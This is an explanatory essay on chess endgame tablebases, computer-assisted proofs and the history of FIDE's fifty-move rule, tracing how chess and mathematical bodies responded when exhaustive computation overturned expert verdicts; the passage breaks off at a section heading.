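# How institutions respond when exhaustive computation contradicts settled expert rules

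## Exhaustive computation and the rules it can contradict

In 1851 the chess analysts Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling published an assessment of the endgame of king and two bishops against king and knight, which most players came to regard as a draw. Stiller (1996) reports in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* that two independent computer analyses in the 1980s showed that the assessment was incorrect and that the side with the bishops can force a win.

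An exhaustive computation examines every case in a finite domain, so its result does not depend on judgement or sampling. Experts study some cases closely and generalise from what those have in common, and their conclusions pass into textbooks and sometimes into written rules. A computation can contradict these conclusions wherever a computer can check every case. When it finds a case that the experts got wrong, whoever is in charge of the rules must decide how to respond. In chess, this is a sports federation. In mathematics, it is journals and prize committees, and the dispute is often over whether a calculation counts as a proof at all.

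### Solving a game backwards

Retrograde analysis starts from a game's finished positions, where the rules determine the result, and works backward, labelling each earlier position as won, lost or drawn. According to Stiller, its mathematical justification was implicit in a 1913 paper by Ernst Zermelo. He credits the practical method to Richard Bellman, who observed in 1965 that a computer could store every position of a small enough game and pass the results back from one position to the next.

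A game with seven stones is enough to show the method. Two players take turns removing one or two stones, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Ferguson's textbook *Game Theory* opens with take-away games like this one.

The analysis works backward from the empty pile, where the player to move has lost because the opponent has just taken the last stone. Zero stones is therefore lost at depth 0. A player facing one or two stones can empty the pile at once, so both positions are won at depth 1. Three stones can only become two or one, both won for the opponent, so three is lost at depth 2. From four or five, a player can leave three, so both are won at depth 3. Six can only become five or four, both won for the opponent, so six is lost at depth 4. From seven, a player can take one stone and leave six, so seven is won at depth 5.

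| Stones left | Piles the player to move can leave | Label for the player to move | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | lost | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | won | 1 |
| 2 | 1 or 0 | won | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 1 | lost | 2 |
| 4 | 3 or 2 | won | 3 |
| 5 | 4 or 3 | won | 3 |
| 6 | 5 or 4 | lost | 4 |
| 7 | 6 or 5 | won | 5 |

Depth here counts single moves by either player, on the assumption that the winner hurries and the loser delays.

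Let W(n) be the set of positions that a given player can win in exactly n single moves. If it is that player's turn, an unlabelled position joins W(n + 1) when at least one move leads to W(n). If it is the opponent's turn, the position joins W(n + 1) only when every move leads to some W(k) with k no greater than n. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* (2023) describes a program with a machine-checked proof of correctness and gives the procedure in this form. It lists the preconditions as finitely many positions, finitely many moves forwards and backwards from each, and a way to recognise a finished game.

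In chess, a rule that calls a position lost when every available move loses would wrongly count stalemate as a loss. A stalemated player has no legal move but is not in check, so it is trivially true that every move loses, yet the game is a draw. In *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, the computer scientist Joe Hurd avoids this problem in his definition of a won position by excluding positions without moves from the test for the losing side and counting checkmates separately.

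Otherwise the method works for chess much as it does for the stones. The program lists every checkmate with the chosen pieces, works backward to find the positions one move earlier, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. Unlike stones, pieces can move back and forth forever, so the program never labels some positions as a win for either side, and these are draws. Because a capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, the program needs the results for those endings first.

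The obstacle to exhaustive computation is the number of positions. For most endings with six pieces and no pawns, Stiller's program considered 462 × 62 × 61 × 60 × 59 arrangements, about 6.2 billion. There are 462 ways to place the two kings on non-adjacent squares, counting rotations and reflections of the board as one. Each of the other four pieces can then occupy any free square.

### What a tablebase records

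An endgame tablebase is a stored table giving the result with best play for every chess position with certain pieces. Most tables also give a depth, and Haworth (2000), in *Strategies for Constrained Optimisation*, distinguishes three ways of counting it:

- Depth to mate is the number of moves to checkmate.
- Depth to conversion is the number of moves to the capture or promotion that turns one ending into another, or to mate if that comes sooner.
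- Depth to a zeroing move is the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move, or again to mate.

For any won position, the zeroing depth is never larger than the conversion depth, and the conversion depth is never larger than the depth to mate. The zeroing and conversion depths are equal when there are no pawns on the board, but they can differ widely when there are. Haworth lists a position of queen and pawn against queen, with the pawn two steps from promotion, where the zeroing depth is 71 moves, the conversion depth 107 and the depth to mate 118.

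The zeroing depth takes its name from the fifty-move rule. Under *Article 9* of the laws issued by FIDE, the world chess federation, a player may claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Either one resets the count to zero.

Huntington and Haworth (2015) point out in *Depth to mate and the 50-move rule* that the most popular depth-to-mate tables, Eugene Nalimov's, do not take the 50-move rule into account. The tables can therefore list a position as a win when a player could get at most a draw from it in a game. Even when a position can be won within the rule's limit, the quickest route to mate may exceed that limit. Haworth gives an example of queen against two knights with thirteen moves left before a draw can be claimed. Three queen moves are equally good by depth to mate, but only one of them forces a capture in time.

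### Reducing a theorem to a calculation

The lost piles in the table for the stone game are 0, 3 and 6, which suggests that every multiple of three is lost. This is true, but the table does not prove it for a pile of three thousand. The proof is that whatever the player facing a multiple of three removes, the opponent can remove enough to bring their combined total to three. Most theorems of interest cover infinitely many cases, so a computer can settle them only after someone has reduced them to a finite number of cases.

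In a computer-assisted proof, people reduce a theorem to a calculation, and a computer carries it out. *Machine-Assisted Proofs ICM 2018 Panel* (Davenport, Poonen and colleagues, 2018) includes Harald Helfgott's account of his proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which states that every odd number from 7 upwards is the sum of three primes. Helfgott proved the statement for all odd numbers from 10²⁷ on using mathematical analysis, which left a finite set far too large to check number by number. An earlier computation had confirmed that every even number from 4 to 4 × 10¹⁸ is the sum of two primes. Helfgott and David Platt used a computer to construct a sequence of primes that extends past 10²⁷, with every gap smaller than 4 × 10¹⁸. For any odd number in the remaining range, subtracting a suitable prime in the sequence gives an even number that the earlier computation covered. That even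 number is the sum of two primes, so the original is the sum of three. A reader of such a proof has to be satisfied both that only these cases remained and that the programs checked them correctly.

A formal proof spells out every step in a logical language so that a machine can check it. People write formal proofs in programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Coq and HOL Light, which may find many of the smaller steps automatically. A small part of the program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step. Hurd's *Formally Verified Endgame Tables* describes the design that Robin Milner introduced with the Edinburgh LCF system, in which "theorem" is a protected type of data that the rest of the program can create only by applying the kernel's rules of inference. A mistake in the large and complicated parts of the assistant may make a proof attempt fail, but it should not let a false step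 through. Trust in the result then depends on the kernel and on the definitions that people wrote at the start, since the kernel cannot check whether a definition captures what its writer meant.

Hurd's work on chess shows how much care the definitions take. He translated FIDE's articles on the board, the pieces and checkmate into the proof assistant HOL4, and from them derived tables for all four-piece endings without pawns. The derivation also relies on a separate engine for handling very large sets of positions. Querying a table yields a theorem, for instance that White can force mate from a given position within fifteen moves but not within fourteen. Hurd had to add a requirement that all the pieces stand on the board, because without it his formal rules would have described chess on an infinite board. Hurd and Haworth make the point more generally in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*.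 They think endgame tables should be faithful to the game because people increasingly see the endgame through them, and the tables in effect define it for those people.

### Belief, rule and purpose

Hurd's tables were calculated using the laws of chess as premises, so they cannot show those laws to be false. This matters for the fifty-move rule, where three things are easily confused. *The Saving 75-move rule* (Hashemi, 2023), a paper for chess arbiters, mentions all three: the former belief that every winnable ending could be won within fifty moves; the rule itself, which lets a player claim a draw at that point; and the rule's purpose, which Hashemi gives as preventing someone from playing on indefinitely in a position that cannot be won.

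A single counterexample refutes the belief that every won chess ending can be won within fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Two bishops against a knight is one such ending, since Haworth puts its longest win at 66 moves before the first capture.

The rule is an instruction, so no position can be a counterexample to it. Suppose the players of the stone game agree that the game is drawn if stones remain after four moves. Winning with seven stones takes five moves, so it would be a mistake to believe that four are always enough. But the agreement makes the seven-stone game a draw, and nothing in the table contradicts that. A computation can work out the effects of a limit. Haworth proposed a further measure, the smallest k for which a position can be won without risk of a draw claim under a k-move rule. With a complete table of that measure, an official could see exactly which wins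 a limit of 50, 75 or 100 moves would cancel, but would still have to choose the limit.

Refuting a belief removes one reason for a rule, and how much that matters depends on the rule's purpose. If the aim is to spare defenders from attempts to win that can never succeed, a win in 66 moves counts against the rule, because the rule also stops an attempt that would have succeeded. If the aim is to finish the round on time, very long wins are if anything a reason to keep the limit. Haworth acknowledged the second aim, naming the welfare of defenders and the schedules of tournament directors as the main concerns of his day. He still saw a case for waiving the rule when a player can demonstrably achieve a theoretical win, and argued that these concerns need not apply to computer-assisted play.

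The rule may also never have rested firmly on the belief. Ruy López proposed the limit in 1561, and Haworth suggests he was perhaps serving the interests of fellow coffee-house professionals who played for wagers. Pietro Carrera later favored twenty-four moves, according to Hashemi, and La Bourdonnais argued for sixty. Because players disagreed about the number in this way, it looks more like a convention than a finding about endgames.

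In mathematics, exhaustive computation tends to conflict less with what experts believe about a theorem than with the rule that a referee should check a proof before a journal prints it. Helfgott's computation, for example, agreed with what experts already believed. The rule keeps errors out of the literature and helps ensure that somebody besides the author understands the argument. A very long calculation may satisfy the first aim but do little for the second. In his part of the panel report, Bjorn Poonen raises questions that rerunning the program would not answer. He asks what should happen when the referee is not qualified to redo a computation, when it is too expensive to run twice, or when it depends on proprietary software that nobody outside the company can inspect.

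### Who decides, and how they respond

FIDE can change the Laws of Chess. Its Rules Commission proposes amendments, and its General Assembly, the organization's highest authority (FIDE, 2020), votes on them. FIDE followed this process for the laws that took effect in January 2023. A game must follow those laws to be rated by FIDE, which merely recommends the laws for other competitive games (FIDE, 2022). FIDE can thus decide how a game is scored, but it cannot change whether White could have won with unlimited moves.

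Journal editors choose a paper's reviewers, decide whether to publish it, and determine what the author must supply with the text, such as code or a machine-readable proof. Poonen noted that by 2018 almost all mathematics journals were publishing papers that depend on machine computations, so the open questions were mostly about the conditions for publishing them. An editor's refusal does not make a theorem false, and other mathematicians can still build on a result that no journal has published. Prize committees judge only whether a proof meets the conditions of a particular award and who should receive it.

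Any of these bodies may accept a computation, treating the result as settled and bringing its own verdicts or rules into line. It may verify first, delaying its decision until a further check is complete, whether that is a second program by other people, a referee's report or a formal proof. Or it may resist, keeping its rule unchanged, even if it does not doubt the calculation. A federation can grant that a win exists and still score the game as a draw, as FIDE has done for every ending since 1992, when it dropped its exceptions to the fifty-move limit.

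## Chess endgame verdicts that tablebases confirmed or refuted

Endgame manuals give a verdict on each combination of pieces, for instance that queen against two bishops is generally a draw. In the 1980s the computer scientist Ken Thompson computed tablebases for many five-piece endings, and Lewis Stiller soon extended the work to six pieces. Anyone could then compare the manuals' verdicts with the computed result for every position in these endings.

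Comparing tablebase results with expert verdicts still takes some judgement because, as Stiller points out, "general win" has no precise definition. It means roughly that the stronger side wins from all normal starting positions, even if it draws from a few, such as those where it loses a piece at once. The percentage of winning positions does not show whether an ending is a general win, because in a random position the side to move can often capture something immediately. White, moving first, wins 78 percent of the positions with rook and knight against two knights, yet Stiller does not regard that ending as a general win.

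### Two supposed draws

In 1634, Alessandro Salvio judged queen against two bishops to be a general draw, and Giovanni Lolli agreed in his endgame treatise of 1763. According to Stiller, this assessment stood substantially unchanged until Thompson computed the ending and found wins of up to 71 moves. *Chess Endgame Records* (Haworth, 2013) lists 71 as the depth to conversion. The longest win takes 81 moves when counted to mate.

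Lolli was wrong about the ending as a whole but right about the part he had analysed. He knew of a fortress, a setup that the attacker cannot break, in which the black king stands on g7 with the bishops beside it on f6 and g6. From there play can lead to a position with the white king on h5, the queen on e8 and the bishops on f6 and f5, which is a draw if White has to move but a loss for Black if Black has to move. Stiller confirms that this is the only such position in the ending and that Lolli discovered it. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, print unsigned comments by a chess master, who inferred from the computer's results that Lolli's fortress, perhaps along with a few similar setups, is the bishops' only reliable way to draw.

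Horwitz and Kling's 1851 verdict that a knight can draw against two bishops also relied on a fortress. The defender places the knight diagonally next to a corner, on b2, b7, g2 or g7, and keeps the king close by. John Roycroft, an endgame scholar who edited the magazine *EG*, questioned the analysis in a 1972 book, and at his suggestion Thompson computed the ending in 1983. The computation showed that the bishops win from all but a few elementary or bizarre positions, although the win can take 66 moves.

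Roycroft's description of one such win, which Michie and Hayes-Michie reproduce, shows that the Horwitz and Kling defense appears in perfect play but does not last, which the nineteenth-century analysts had missed. White pushes the defender back over about fourteen moves, and Black takes up the Horwitz and Kling formation. White then needs about eight moves to reach one of only four positions from which the black king must leave and cannot rebuild the fortress in any corner. After more than twenty further moves of maneuvering, which Roycroft could not find in any textbook, the king ends up at the edge of the board and Black loses the knight.

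### Analysts who were right about long wins

Other analysts had claimed that some endings take longer to win than players supposed. Analysts had studied rook and bishop against rook since at least François-André Philidor in the mid-eighteenth century, and in 1864 Alfred Crosskill argued that winning it can require more than fifty moves. Thompson's computation confirmed this, and Haworth gives the maximum as 59 moves to conversion.

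Aleksei Troitsky reached a similar conclusion about two knights against a pawn in 1934. Two knights cannot force mate against a bare king, but they sometimes can if the opponent has a pawn, because the pawn's moves prevent stalemate. The longest win takes 114 moves to conversion, and the greatest zeroing depth is 82 moves, also well above fifty. Troitsky drew on earlier work and particularly praised the systematic analysis in an eighteenth-century manuscript.

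Both men were defending a fairly modest claim, which an analyst could establish by studying a single position for years. A general verdict on an endgame covers millions of positions that nobody has looked at.

Friedrich Amelung, who edited a chess column in Riga, took an unusually quantitative approach to endings. In 1900 he published approximate counts of the rook-against-knight positions that White could win within given numbers of moves, the earliest such table that Stiller knows of. He mentioned that the mathematician Theodor Molien had already made exact counts for a four-piece ending. In 1902 Amelung turned to six-piece endings, and he came to believe that, as a general rule, two knights had no hope against rook and bishop. He ran a newspaper contest for the best solution to an example. He died in 1909, and later writers dismissed or forgot many of his claims.

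In his 1940 study of endings without pawns, Max Euwe, a mathematician and former world champion, granted the rook and bishop excellent winning chances but wrote that Amelung's stronger claim "seems to be untrue". Most standard manuals also denied that the ending was a general win. In 1972, the year he questioned Horwitz and Kling, Roycroft wrote that it was "known to be a draw".

Stiller's computation largely confirmed Amelung's verdict. Stiller classes rook and bishop against two knights as a general win, with White winning 96 percent of positions when moving first. The longest win takes 223 moves to conversion. Haworth (2003), in *Endgames' EGTs causing rule changes*, dates this result to 1991, the year before FIDE restored the fifty-move limit for all endings. Amelung could hardly have worked out a win that long by hand. His verdict was also a generalization from positions he had studied.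 It proved better than Euwe's, but in 1940 nobody could show which of them was right.

### The longest known wins

Stiller's 1996 paper also contains a 243-move win with rook and knight against two knights, in which White cannot safely capture a knight until move 243. According to Haworth, Thompson confirmed the figure in 1999. Seven-piece tables have since produced wins more than twice as long. The following maxima come from Haworth's list, converted from single moves by either player to ordinary chess moves.

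| Pieces | Ending | Moves to conversion | Moves to mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | bishop and knight against knight | 77 | 107 |
| 6 | rook and knight against two knights | 243 | 262 |
| 7 | queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight | 517 | 545 |
| 7 | queen and pawn against rook, bishop and knight | not listed | 549 |

The five-piece entry is the longest win among five-piece endings without pawns. The figures of 517 and 545 both describe queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight, with 517 counting moves to conversion and 545 counting moves to mate, so 545 is not a longer record. The fifty-move rule makes the 517 figure the relevant one. The 549-move record is also measured to mate and comes from tables that the Lomonosov team in Moscow made available in 2013.

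Haworth forecast an even chance that the longest eight-piece mate would take at least 1,200 moves if the maximum kept growing about tenfold with every three pieces added. The forecast rests on only five data points, the maxima for three to seven pieces.

### Learning from a table that gives no reasons

A table can list the best move in every position of a 243-move win without giving the reason for any of them. Stiller calls the play in such record positions "fairly impenetrable". Thompson used a much easier ending to begin testing whether people can learn from a table anyway, which is a separate question from whether their verdicts were right.

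Queen against rook is a win for the queen, as players had always believed, and it never needs more than 31 moves to conversion. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, recalls that he and Thompson challenged strong players to win it against the tablebase. The players said it was easy, then failed repeatedly. Rubery, in the newspaper column *MARK RUBERY CHESS*, suggests that it had seemed easy because tournament defenders usually do not know how to make it difficult.

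In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne played the ending twice against Thompson's chess machine, Belle, which used the table. According to DavidMMIX's *Browne v Belle*, the first game stopped after 45 moves, when Browne conceded a draw under the fifty-move rule. He prepared better for the rematch and captured the rook on move fifty. DavidMMIX describes the last sixteen moves as repeated zugzwang, in which any move the opponent makes worsens their position. Perfect play would have taken at least nineteen fewer moves. Browne had therefore learned to win within the limit, but not to play as accurately as the table.

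Friedel describes another successful learner, Peter Leko, who later became a leading grandmaster. At fourteen, Leko also failed against the computer at first. That night he worked out a strategy in his head as he lay in bed, and at breakfast he played flawlessly and won. He used the table as a demanding opponent and worked out the reasoning himself. Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov were less successful when Friedel sat them down together in a tournament press room, though they made only one hurried attempt.

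Roycroft wanted to know what would happen with an ending too complex for an unaided specialist to master. In a test by Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett, reported in 1980, he had played the winning side of rook against knight, where the longest win takes 27 moves to conversion, without error. For the experiment he described in *Expert Against Oracle* (1988), which Michie and Hayes-Michie reprint, he chose two bishops against a knight, an ending with about 250 million positions.

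From October 1984 Roycroft studied the ending with any aid he liked except the table, though he was allowed twelve sample variations already taken from it. The first part of the experiment measured his play after this preparation, and the second measured it after he had been free to consult the table as much as he wanted. For any position, the table gave only all the best moves and the number of moves remaining.

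Michie and Hayes-Michie summarize the outcome as "at least partial mastery", with the ending as a whole still beyond Roycroft. His 1983 description in *EG* suggests where he had trouble. He could explain how White breaks the fortress and how the knight finally falls, but access to every correct move had not given him a rule for choosing among them in the long phase in between. He wrote that this phase was sometimes one of "excruciating slowness and mystery".

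The same researchers next tried queen against two bishops, which they expected to be harder still. Roycroft sent thirteen masters and analysts, among them John Nunn and Jan Timman, the moves of a 71-move win and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied, and they asked to remain anonymous. One saw no special phases in the play. Another divided it at moves 5, 24 and 60. The third divided it after moves 10 and 43 and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. Roycroft had enclosed his five-phase account of the bishops' ending as a possible guide, so the two who found phases may have been following his example.

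The longest reply is also the most informative about learning. Its author recognized each maneuver as one that players already knew, but could find no pattern in the order in which the computer used them. The author suspected that there might be none, and wondered whether the phases that people "invent" when translating such play are really there. On this view, the most useful thing players learned from the computer was that the ending is a win. A player who knows this will try to win it, perhaps successfully, where before the same player might have agreed to a draw.

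Michie and Hayes-Michie hoped that software would extract human concepts from tables, but in 1988 they were still testing their program on whether a position with two kings and a rook is legal. In practice, people did much of the work of explaining the tables. Nunn published endgame books in 1992 and 1994 that draw on Thompson's tables, and Haworth credits him with doing as much as anyone to make the raw data useful to players.

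### Which judgements held up

The refuted verdicts are the best known but are not typical. Müller and Haworth (2013), in *Rook versus Bishop*, describe endgame theory as fairly stable and say that verdicts on major positions very seldom change. In Tilburg in 1991, for example, Karpov and Kasparov reached bishop and two knights against rook, a draw according to theory. They played another fifty moves without result, and Stiller then showed by exhaustive analysis that the position could not have been won even with unlimited time.

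Müller and Haworth give two examples where the verdict on a whole type of ending changed: two bishops against a knight, and queen with g- and h-pawns against a lone queen. Theory had assumed that the two extra pawns must win, but Nunn pointed out in 2005 that the ending is usually a draw if the defending king is well placed. So experts could err in either direction, although the older mistakes described above were all wins judged to be draws. The length of the wins helps explain those mistakes, because a win looks like a draw when players can't see that far ahead. According to the long reply to Roycroft, even the best players can hardly see ahead a tenth of a seventy-move win.

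In Rio de Janeiro in 1979, Timman beat Dragoljub Velimirović in an ending with a rook and a pawn on a2 against a bishop and a pawn on a3. André Chéron's 1948 analysis implied that White always wins this ending, and Mark Dvoretsky later took the same view in his well-known manual. The tables show that White wins 81 percent of the positions when moving first, but only 39 percent when Black moves first. Timman published a more detailed analysis in 1981 of the squares where the black king is safe, and Müller and Haworth found it correct.

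The game was a draw until Velimirović made a mistake on move 68. White then needed 36 moves to force a capture, and over the next 35 neither player gave away more than nine moves compared with perfect play. Timman had Chéron's work to start from, and adjournments gave him and his assistant Ulf Andersson time to improve on it, so he did not have to find all of this at the board.

The verdicts that failed were mostly generalizations from a few studied lines to an entire ending. Experts did much better when they kept to positions they had worked through, as Lolli did with his zugzwang and Timman with the safe squares. Even then, calling a position a draw was risky, because analysts might have overlooked a winning plan. A 1989 game between Sergei Tiviakov and Korsunsky reached a position with rook and two pawns against bishop and two pawns, which Müller repeatedly described as a fortress. Jonathan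 Hawkins pointed out in 2012 that White can win. One way is to exchange a pair of pawns, which players normally expect to help the defender. The tablebases show that White wins after the exchange, though conversion can take another fifty moves.

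## Why FIDE extended the fifty-move rule and then restored it

Players were arguing over wins that took more than fifty moves about a century before computers began to find them. In a Canadian correspondence tournament around 1880, a player lost his queen for a knight on the sixth move. Instead of resigning, he called on his opponent, Shaw, to mate him within fifty moves or concede a draw, and the tournament director ruled in his favor. The chess historian Edward Winter reprints the *Chess Monthly*'s comments on the case in *Chess*, a collection of reports about the rule. The magazine thought the rule existed to stop players from dragging out games they could not win, and that it should apply only in difficult endgames. Even in those endgames the rule seemed unjust to the magazine, because there were many natural positions where "the win is easily demonstrated analytically" but takes more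 than fifty moves.

The rule of that period differed from the modern one. Ruy López had given a limit of fifty moves in his 1561 book, but by 1800, according to Hashemi, players could claim a draw only in certain types of ending, which varied from one set of rules to another. The count began when someone asked for it, and captures and pawn moves did not restart it. According to Haworth, the rules of the 1883 London tournament were the first to restart the count after a capture or pawn move.

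The American rules in force at New York in 1889 did not mention pawn moves. Max Judd demanded a fifty-move count against Mikhail Chigorin, and during the count each player promoted a pawn. When Judd claimed his draw after fifty moves, the umpire ordered him to play on and then awarded the game to Chigorin, who later tied for first prize.

A dispute in Paris in 1895 came closer to the modern problem. Janowsky had two knights against Mieses's two pawns, and Mieses demanded a fifty-move count. Janowsky objected that the French rule allowed sixty. He captured a pawn on move 78, which restarted the count, and 59 moves later the players adjourned in a drawn position, so the umpire never had to choose between the two limits. But the editor of the French magazine *La Stratégie* asked what the umpire should have done if Janowsky had been about to give mate on the 65th or 70th move of the count. In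 1891 the magazine had shown that a win with two knights against a pawn can take 70 or 75 moves. Hashemi therefore dates the first known exceptions too late, to the early twentieth century.

### From a formula to a list of endings

FIDE first used a formula to set move limits for long wins. Hashemi reports that under a 1928 law, if an ending theoretically required more than fifty moves to force mate, the limit was twice the required number. The limit for rook and bishop against rook was 132 moves, because analysts believed the win could take 66. Doubling the number left room for imperfect play, and FIDE did not have to rewrite the law whenever someone discovered a longer win. But arbiters needed an agreed maximum for each ending, and nobody could calculate one in 1928.

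In 1952 FIDE replaced the formula with a flat allowance of 100 moves, which applied only if the players agreed to it before the game. The law did not name the endings, so that it could cover any that analysts discovered later. By 1965 it gave no number either, and allowed an increase for "certain positions" if the positions and the number of moves had been established before the game. Haworth (2000), in *The 50-move rule*, inserts "by who?" when quoting a nearly identical article from 1974, which did not say who should establish them.

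FIDE then began to name the endings itself. According to Haworth's chronology, it granted 100 moves to two knights against a pawn in 1978, to one type of rook and pawn against bishop and pawn in 1982, and to rook and bishop against rook in 1984. The 1982 addition followed Jan Timman's 1979 win over Dragoljub Velimirović. It is unclear whether that ending needed an exception. According to Hashemi, Timman and Ulf Andersson showed that the stronger side can win it in just under fifty moves, while Haworth lists it with a maximum of at least 54. FIDE dropped the exception at the next revision.

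In 1983 EG's *A Prophecy Fulfilled* printed Ken Thompson's computed line of play with two bishops against a knight as evidence that a computer can change endgame theory. The following year John Roycroft published "A Proposed Revision of the '50-Move Rule'" in the *ICCA Journal*, a computer-chess periodical. Haworth writes that Roycroft wanted to allow more moves in other endings and that FIDE did not agree.

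The proposal followed from FIDE's own practice. FIDE allowed extra moves for rook and bishop against rook because some wins take 59, and two bishops against a knight, where some take 66, had at least as good a claim. A few years later FIDE accepted part of this argument. Its next list included two bishops against a knight and two other endings that Thompson had computed, queen against two bishops and queen against two knights. Haworth notes that computer results were plentiful by 1988 but still came from a single source, so FIDE extended the rule for these endings without waiting for independent replication.

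The new list had six endings, and FIDE cut the allowance from 100 moves to 75. Haworth's figures below give the most moves the winner may need before a capture, a pawn move or mate.

| Ending | On the list of six? | Longest phase |
|---|---|---|
| rook and bishop against rook | yes | 59 |
| queen against two knights | yes | 63 |
| two bishops against knight | yes | 66 |
| queen and pawn on the seventh rank against queen | yes | 69 |
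| queen against two bishops | yes | 71 |
| two knights against pawn | yes | 82 |
| queen and rook against queen | no | 60 |
| queen and pawn on the sixth rank against queen | no | 71 |
| bishop and knight against knight | no | 77 |

The limit of 75 moves was too low for one of the listed endings, and the list left out others that need more than fifty. With queen and pawn against queen, the longest phase occurs with the pawn on a6, and the attacker still had only fifty moves to advance it.

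An allowance of 75 moves also left little room for human error. Walter Browne took fifty moves to beat Thompson's machine with queen against rook, a win that needed at most 31. At that rate, about 1.6 times the necessary number, the longest win with two bishops against a knight would take about 106 moves. The 100-move clauses had allowed for such inaccuracy, at least in the endings they covered. Under the 75-move clauses, a player with one of the longest wins had to play almost perfectly, which in 1989 required the tablebase.

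### Conflicting dates and counts

Published histories of the rule disagree on several points, most of which the surviving rulebooks can settle.

Haworth writes that FIDE first allowed variations in the fifty-move rule in 1974, but Hashemi gives versions from 1928, 1952 and 1965, and cites a FIDE code published in 1944 for the 1928 version. The 1974 article was probably a reissue, since it repeats the substance of the 1965 one.

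The number of endings with a 100-move limit is harder to establish. Hashemi cites a 1985 edition of the laws, co-written by Božidar Kažić, for the same three endings that Haworth names. Golubenko's *A Game That Outlasted the Day (4)* (2026) also lists three, but has queen and pawn against queen in place of rook and pawn against bishop and pawn. A month later, in *A Game That Outlasted the Day (5)* (2026), he corrected this to eight, which he says FIDE introduced as an experiment in 1984 and confirmed in a consolidated edition in 1988. Five of the eight, including the elementary mate with bishop and knight, are not in Haworth's list of endings that can need more than fifty moves. A committee without complete tables might still have included them, so Golubenko's version is possible, but the case for three is stronger.

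The count of six 75-move clauses is well supported. Hashemi takes it from FIDE's published laws of 1989, and Haworth takes it from notes by Kažić and the American grandmaster Edmar Mednis, both titled "The 50-Move Rule Adapted", which the *ICCA Journal* printed that year. The count of seven comes from a message Haworth posted in February 2000 asking for help with his research. In an article published the next month, he removed rook and pawn against bishop and pawn from the list, explaining that it was no longer an exception.

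Haworth dates the change to 1988, while Hashemi and Golubenko date it to 1989. Both would be right if FIDE adopted the change in 1988 and put it into force in 1989. A game from Belgrade in February 1989 fits this explanation. Ivan Nikolić captured Goran Arsović's last pawn on move 167, leaving rook and bishop against rook, and the game was drawn on move 269. Golubenko concludes that the players were counting to 100 moves.

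The sources disagree most about when FIDE ended the exceptions. Haworth says FIDE restored the fifty-move limit for all endings in 1992, citing "Back to Fifty", a 1993 *ICCA Journal* piece by Bob Herschberg and Jaap van den Herik. Golubenko gives 2001, but that cannot be right, because Gletsos (2000), in *The 50 move rule according to the latest FIDE laws*, quoted a version of Article 9.3 that had no exceptions and had been in force since July 1, 1997.

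But the change in 1992 was less complete than Haworth suggests. The Chess Variant Pages' *The F.I.D.E. Laws of Chess* preserves the version that preceded the 1997 laws. Its Article 10.12 sets the limit at fifty moves and names no endings, but still allows a higher limit for certain positions if the organizers announce the limit and the positions before the event. An editorial note mentions the 223-move win that Lewis Stiller found in 1991. Marc Plum, whose message Gletsos was answering, had found similar wording in the US Chess Federation's 1993 rulebook. This text also fits a case from 1995, when Alexander Khalifman claimed a draw before making his fiftieth move. That was a mistake under Article 10.12, but it would have been correct from 1997 if he had written the move down and declared it. So FIDE abolished its own list of endings in 1992 and the organizers' power to make exceptions in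 1997.

| Year | Limit | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1561 | 50 (Ruy López) | none known |
| 1883 | 50 from the player's request (London) | none in the rule |
| 1928 | 50 | twice the theoretical number for longer wins |
| 1952 | 50 | 100, if the players agree before the game |
| 1965 | 50 | unspecified, if settled before the game |
| 1978–1984 | 50 | 100 for named endings, probably three |
| 1988 or 1989 | 50 | 75 for six named endings |
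| 1992 | 50 | only those that organizers announce beforehand |
| 1997 | 50 | none |
| 2014 | 50 on a claim, 75 automatically | none |

The Chess Programming Wiki places the whole attempt to add exceptions to the fifty-move rule at the beginning of the 1990s, but by then FIDE was about to abandon it.

### The argument for a single limit

Haworth writes that FIDE "gave up the chase" after Stiller's discovery. As Gletsos understands it, the Rules Commission did not think the very few positions that may require more than fifty moves warranted exceptions in over-the-board play. Together with the arbiters' concerns that Hashemi describes, these remarks suggest four reasons for restoring the rule: the list of exceptions would keep growing, the positions are rare, arbiters need a single move limit, and games must end.

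Later computations confirmed the first premise. Haworth's list for 2000 already contained eight five-piece and 25 six-piece endings in which a phase can exceed fifty moves. *Chess endgames*, by Bourzutschky, Tamplin and Haworth, later reported that the rule affects 63 of the 135 six-piece endings without pawns, including those where it only delays a win. Under the 1928 formula, the limits would also have had to rise, to 446 moves for the 223-move win and to 1,034 for the 517-move win later found in a seven-piece table.

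Growth alone does not rule out a short list, however, because FIDE could have kept exceptions for the endings that people actually reach and ignored the rest. Haworth thought in 2003 that the long five-piece endings most likely to arise in a game were two knights against a pawn, and queen and pawn against queen. The first premise therefore depends on the second, which is that the positions are rare enough to ignore.

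Wins of more than fifty moves are rare in rook and bishop against rook, though the ending itself is not. Bourzutschky and colleagues give an average of 1.4 moves to conversion for its won positions and a maximum of 59. Immediate captures pull the average down, but positions near the maximum are clearly unusual. Such long wins are more common with two bishops against a knight, where they make up 11 percent of wins in Haworth's figures, but that ending seldom occurs.

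Even when players reach one of these endings, the move limit is often not what prevents the win. In 1977 David Bronstein had two bishops against József Pintér's knight and needed 54 moves to force a capture. Two moves later, Pintér's play had reduced this to 44, just few enough to prevent a draw claim. But Bronstein allowed him to set up the Horwitz and Kling fortress in three different corners, and they agreed to a draw on move 117. In Wegner against Johnsen in 1991, Black had a queen and a pawn one step from promotion against a queen. He could have forced the promotion in 13 moves and was allowed 75, but the game was still a draw.

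Golubenko makes a similar point about Mikhail Botvinnik's win over the Bulgarian master Nikolay Minev, also with queen and pawn against queen. The tables give mate in 60 from the start of this ending, and Golubenko thinks no human could find the more than 45 exact moves needed to get a second queen. Botvinnik went wrong at once, and then Minev moved his king to a square that Paul Keres had mistakenly recommended, which cut the distance to mate to 35 moves. So the second premise holds fairly well for tournament play between people, but it would not hold for opponents who can consult a tablebase.

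### One number for the arbiter

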